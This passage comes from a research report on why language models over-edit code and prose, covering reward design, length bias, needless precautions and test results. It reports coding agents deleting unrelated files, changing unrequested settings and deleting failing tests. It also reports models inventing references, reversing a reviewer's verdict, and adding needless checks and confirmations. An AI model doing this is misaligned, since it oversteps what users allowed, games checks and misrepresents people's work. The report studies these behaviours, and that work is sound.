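|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Both | 78.2% | 0.050 |

When trained with a reward for correctness alone, the model had nearly four times as much excess as with the full reward and produced slightly fewer working repairs. In these programs, the smallest working edit is almost always the right one, so a penalty for size also guides the model towards the correct repair. This may not be true of real software.

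Zhu and colleagues do not list the untrained model's excess on the same test with these results, so the results do not show whether the correctness reward increased over-editing. They do report the untrained model's results for another version of the experiment, in which every program had exactly one bug. Its excess there was 0.089 and its pass rate was 74.5 per cent. The main test includes programs with two bugs, and the trained models also had a higher excess on it than on the one-bug version, so the difference between 0.089 and 0.189 does not show that the reward doubled over-editing.

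The trained models' results allow a rough estimate of the untrained model's excess on the main test. After reinforcement learning, the excess was 0.024 on the one-bug test and 0.050 on the main test. After rejection-sampled SFT, it was 0.061 and 0.107. If the untrained model's excess grew by a similar factor from the one-bug test to the main test, it would be between about 0.16 and 0.19 on the main test. The estimate is weak because DPO's excess grew sevenfold, and Zhu and colleagues trained separate models for the two tests.

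The LoRA results also suggest that the correctness reward left over-editing about where it was, or raised it slightly. With a rank of 1, the smallest possible addition, the model still had an excess of 0.166 on new bugs after training with the full reward. That reward steadily lowers the excess during training, so the untrained model probably started at 0.166 or higher.

Ke and colleagues got a clearer result because they measured over-editing in the same coding model before and after training it with a reward for correctness. The model over-edited more after the training. Rewarding correctness can therefore increase over-editing, but it may not do so in every model.

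### What a cure shows about the cause

Like a better prompt, a training method can remove over-editing without being related to its cause. In the one-bug experiment, all four methods brought the excess below the untrained model's 0.089, to −0.001 after SFT, 0.013 after DPO, 0.024 after reinforcement learning and 0.061 after rejection-sampled SFT. DPO's success doesn't prove that preference training was the original cause, because the same reasoning would make each of the other methods the cause too.

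The DPO result shows that preference training has no built-in bias towards heavier editing. In this experiment, a program ranked the repairs by size, and the model learned to make smaller ones. If preference training makes chatbots over-edit, the cause must be the judgements they learn from.

Staruch and colleagues add another small piece of evidence by also trying their method on a version of Gemma 2 that had been through an additional round of preference training. Its corrections were slightly better than the ordinary version's, so the extra round had not created a habit of polishing that was hard to remove. However, they give no scores for this comparison, and fine-tuning on tens of thousands of corrections could have erased any difference between the two versions.

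The model still made bulky repairs when it was trained with a reward for correctness alone, which included no human judgement of style. Over-editing can therefore survive further training without continued human approval. But the model was already an instruct model, so it could have learned the habit from human preferences earlier, and a reward that ignores the size of an edit would have done little to remove it.

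The experiment with unchanged sentences is a better causal test because it varied a suspected cause. When Staruch and colleagues removed every training example that needed no correction, the model made more unmatched edits, so SFT on unbalanced examples can make a model over-edit. Whether this happened in ordinary chatbots depends on the examples their developers used. For models with public training data, such as OLMo, researchers could count how many correction requests are answered with the unchanged text.

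Researchers could test whether over-editing can arise without human preferences by studying models trained with reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Karouzos and colleagues studied six such versions of OLMo 3 7B. Researchers could give these versions, the base model and the chat version the same programs with planted bugs. If the versions with only reinforcement learning made repairs as large as the chat version's, then over-editing in code would not require SFT or preference training. If their repairs were much smaller, one of those two stages would be the more likely source.

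## Is adding content the same tendency as smoothing wording?

A model can over-edit by smoothing, which replaces unusual wording with typical wording, or by adding new material. For example, it can change "The rumour spread like damp" to "The rumour spread like wildfire", or add a sentence about who started the rumour. In code, it can rewrite an unusual loop in a more common form, or add a check on the inputs.

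The pull towards typical text leads directly to smoother wording, but it doesn't obviously make a text longer. A reward for visible improvement could easily lead to additions, because a longer answer looks as if more work went into it. If smoothing and adding have the same cause, models that smooth wording heavily should also tend to add a lot of content.

### A one-line bug and a 60-line repair

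In an example from Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 clearly added content while fixing a bug. One boundary in a Python function is off by one, and changing a single line is enough to pass all five of the function's tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its new code also passes the tests, but it checks the inputs, handles missing values and resamples a curve, none of which the tests required.

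Zhu and colleagues had 20 models repair the same function five times each. Among the models whose five repairs all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. The task was the same, so this range reflects differences between the models. Newer releases did not always insert fewer lines than the ones they replaced.

### What the extra code does

Zhu and colleagues also classified 530 heavily edited repairs by five models. All the repairs passed their tests and had an excess edit distance of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 defined the classes and assigned the labels, and a repair could belong to several classes.

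| Class | Share of repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks | 64.2% | GPT-5.5 corrected a check on numeric data, but also added code to parse other formats and reject infinite values |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with explicit dictionaries and loops |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 wrote measurements as one array instead of one record per line |
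| Added features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 gave a plot extra lines, a legend and a grid |

Defensive checks and features are additions. Rewritten data flow is closer to smoothing, because the model replaces the author's method with its own. But it is smoothing only if the new version is more typical, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure how predictable the code became. The shares for defensive checks and rewritten data flow add up to 127 per cent, so at least 27 per cent of the repairs contained both.

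Less extreme repairs add defensive checks more often than they rewrite data flow. GPT-5.5 labelled all 8,195 passing repairs using the same method. Among those with an excess between 0.1 and 0.3, it found defensive checks in 34 per cent and rewritten data flow in 11 per cent.

A model's labels could reflect its own standard for what is unnecessary. When five models labelled a sample independently, they agreed well on most classes but only moderately on changed outputs. This agreement makes the labels more credible, though the models could all make the same mistakes.

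The models also over-edited in different ways. The published shares imply that 81 per cent of GPT-5.5's heavily edited repairs contained defensive checks and 14 per cent contained added features. For the other four models, the figures were 53 and 30 per cent. So a model that adds many checks does not necessarily add many features.

Edit size can hide such differences. Zhu and colleagues also measured cognitive complexity, a score that rises with the branches, loops and nesting in a program. When both models used reasoning and received the basic request, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same excess edit distance, about 0.145. But Gemini's repairs added an average of 0.50 points of complexity beyond the minimal fix, about ten times as much as Qwen's.

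### Added claims in prose

Models also add claims when asked to polish prose. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) asked models to improve the grammar and clarity of reviews that scientists had written between 2013 and 2017. They then used Gemini to check whether each polished review contained new technical information. On a sample of 50 reviews, Gemini's answers matched the human verdict 88 per cent of the time.

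Models were more likely to add content when the prompt included the paper under review, did not tell them to preserve the draft's content, or set a word limit above the draft's length. They tended to lengthen the draft towards that limit.

In one example, the reviewer wrote that the results looked good and asked how the authors had trained part of their system. The polished version recommended rejecting the paper, asked for more experiments and criticized the notation. Its comments appeared under headings such as "Supporting Arguments" and "Questions for the Authors". The model seems to have filled in what a conference review usually contains.

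Models sometimes add content even when asked only to correct grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) describe a student's essay arguing that introducing self-driving cars gradually would cause "lingering tension". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku added that the tension would last until production costs fell. It also reversed the student's claim that the cars' drawbacks outweighed their benefits. However, the model had also received an expert's feedback on the essay, which may have led it to change the content.

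A model can also add content without smoothing the wording. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models improve arguments, examined ten of Llama 3.1's revisions from each collection of texts. The model copied stylistic peculiarities of the originals, but when an author had cited references, it invented additional ones. The sample is small, and the model was told to improve the texts.

### Can the fluency prior add material?

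Documents of the same kind tend to share contents as well as wording. Published functions often begin by checking their inputs, reviews often end with questions, and a text with several references is likely to contain another. A model that has learned these patterns could add material for the same reason that it replaces "damp" with "wildfire".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier mixture puts a weight of 0.95 on the source, and that a function has ten places where the prior gives an input check a probability of 0.3. The chance of starting a check at any one place is then 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5 per cent, and the chance of at least one check is about 14 per cent. With greedy decoding, the model would add none. An insertion of 60 lines is therefore hard to explain unless the model gives the source much less weight, for example because it treats "fix this function" as a request to write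 a good version of the function.

Additions also complicate tests that use surprise. Suppose a function has 100 tokens with an average surprise of 1.0, and a model adds 25 tokens of familiar checking code with an average of 0.2. If the original tokens stay equally predictable, the average falls to 105/125, or 0.84. The function seems smoother, although every original token is still there. Total surprise has risen from 100 to 105, so the longer function is less probable as a whole.

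Typicality bias explains smoothing more readily than adding. The formula by Zhang and colleagues assumes that raters respond to the probability of the whole text, so every extra token lowers the reward. If raters instead respond to average predictability per token, familiar padding raises it.

### Rewards for length

A preference for longer answers would reward adding content but not smoothing wording, because replacing "damp" with "wildfire" makes the sentence no more informative or elaborate. The evidence for this preference is stronger than the evidence for typicality bias.

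*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that longer answers are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets, and that RLHF can greatly amplify a slight skew towards length. This is evidence that preference training makes answers longer. Direct comparisons with base models are harder to interpret, because a base model may continue with unrelated text after answering.

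Researchers disagree about how much of this preference is a mistake. According to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), annotators may unconsciously assume that longer answers are more comprehensive. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often have good reason to prefer detail, as in answers to open questions. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but also made reward models worse at predicting human choices overall. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, their failure rate more than doubled.

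Recent measurements show that the bias towards length depends on the reward model and the task. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), every reward model tested favoured the longer candidate on a set of comparisons about utilitarian ethics. Each extra token raised the log-odds of winning by 0.07 to 0.14. If two candidates were otherwise equal, one that was ten tokens longer would have a 67 to 80 per cent chance of winning.

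*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a different result for school maths problems, where an answer can be padded without becoming wrong. An older reward model scored verbose answers higher, but some of the best recent ones scored them lower. Developers may have overcorrected for the bias.

People sometimes reject longer answers too. To test reward models, *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 comparisons in which a person preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. It selected these cases deliberately, so the number does not measure how common they are.

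These results concern answers to questions, not corrections. A reward model trained on questions could also prefer detail when the request is for a one-line fix, but the length experiments don't test this. Length is only one sign of effort. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several related features, so correcting for one can push the language model towards another. A penalty on length alone might not stop a model from adding short but needless checks.

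### Rewards for caution

Developers who examine unnecessary precautions usually dislike them. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair differ only in one fact that makes a precaution unnecessary, such as a note that the data can be regenerated, which removes the need for a backup. Even with this fact available, the eight models took needless precautions in 11.2 to 58.7 per cent of runs. Some added protective code. Others repeated tests or asked the user to confirm a decision again.

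Twenty developers then rated 800 completed runs on a five-point scale. They gave runs with needless precautions an average of 2.58 and would have accepted 38 per cent of them unchanged, compared with 3.85 and 78 per cent for the other runs. This counts against the idea that developers simply like thoroughness. However, the scale referred to maintenance, running time and required corrections, so it drew attention to the drawbacks of extra work. Someone quickly comparing two chatbot answers might still choose the one that looks more thorough.

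Information in the request had more effect than information in the project files. When the request limited how much checking to do, the share of runs with excessive checking fell from 78.5 to 26.4 per cent. When evidence, usually in the project files, showed that a risk could not arise, needless precautions fell only from 39.2 to 30.2 per cent. The models may have overlooked this evidence or failed to apply it. A habit of adding precautions regardless of the surrounding code would also explain the small drop.

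Reinforcement learning on checkable results could create such a habit without any human preference for long code. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 post in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggests that this kind of training has made models afraid of exceptions, the errors that stop a program. Suppose one training task in 50 has a hidden test with an empty input, and the model can't predict which one. Adding a check to every program raises the average pass rate by up to two percentage points, and the other 49 checks don't lower the reward if it doesn't depend on length.

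In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a model trained with a reward for correctness alone still made many additions. Its repairs added 0.68 points of complexity on average, compared with 0.19 when the reward also penalized edit size. As with edit size, there is no figure for the untrained model, so the reward may not have caused these additions.

### Developers' own instructions and wider overreach

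Anthropic's guidance treats unrequested code as a known problem. Its *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, as reproduced in an online prompt library, tells Claude Opus 4.5 not to add features, tidy the code around a bug fix or handle errors that can't occur. According to *Official Claude Prompting*, an independent summary of Anthropic's advice, the model tends to create extra files and unnecessary abstractions. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither explains why the model does this.

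Coding agents, which can run commands and edit files on their own, sometimes go beyond the request in more serious ways. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that deleted unrelated files or changed settings the user had not mentioned. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, did this in 17.1 per cent of runs when the prompt did not state what the agent was allowed to do, and in none when the prompt did. *SNARE* (2026) reports such behaviour in 19.5 per cent of 10,000 runs, though its scenarios were designed to provoke it.

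These actions do not fit a simple preference for longer output. The scoring guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) lists deleting failing tests, which makes the project shorter, alongside unrequested rewrites and broad error handling. A broad interpretation of the task could explain both adding and deleting, but the fluency prior and a reward for length each explain only some cases.

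Agents may also keep editing because a user keeps asking. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a simulated developer sent requests to a coding agent over ten turns, and every model kept editing code that was already adequate. The paper links this to sycophancy. But a repeated request also suggests that the user is dissatisfied, so the agent has some reason to look for another change.

### Do the same models smooth and add?

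Zhu and colleagues ranked models only on code. Karpo and Chernodub tested three of the same models on grammar, which allows a rough comparison. As before, the grammar column gives unmatched edits per 100 annotator edits. In both columns, the models were prompted to edit with restraint, and the code results are for models with reasoning.

| Model | Unmatched grammar edits | Excess edit distance in code |
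|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0.077 |

The three models rank in the same order in both columns, but this would happen by chance one time in six, and the two Claude models are almost tied on grammar. Unmatched grammar edits can also be valid corrections or additions, and the code measure counts rewrites as well as added checks. The comparison is consistent with a general tendency to over-edit, but it cannot show that smoothing and adding have the same cause.

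A better test would use correct but unusual sentences, as well as programs with planted bugs, and count replacements and additions separately. Researchers could run it on the base, SFT and preference-trained versions of several models. If replacements and additions both rose at the same training stage, they would be more likely to share a cause. If base models smoothed text but rarely added checks, the pull towards typical text would explain the smoothing, and later training would explain most of the additions.

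To test the prior over code, researchers could compare how often models add checks with how often similar published functions contain them. If a model added checks much more often, even in projects whose authors rarely used them, the behaviour would need another explanation. Researchers could look for one by using a reward model to score a minimal repair, the same repair with a needless check, and the same repair with a comment of equal length. If the check and the comment raised the score equally, the reward would favour length. If only the check raised it, the reward would favour apparent thoroughness.
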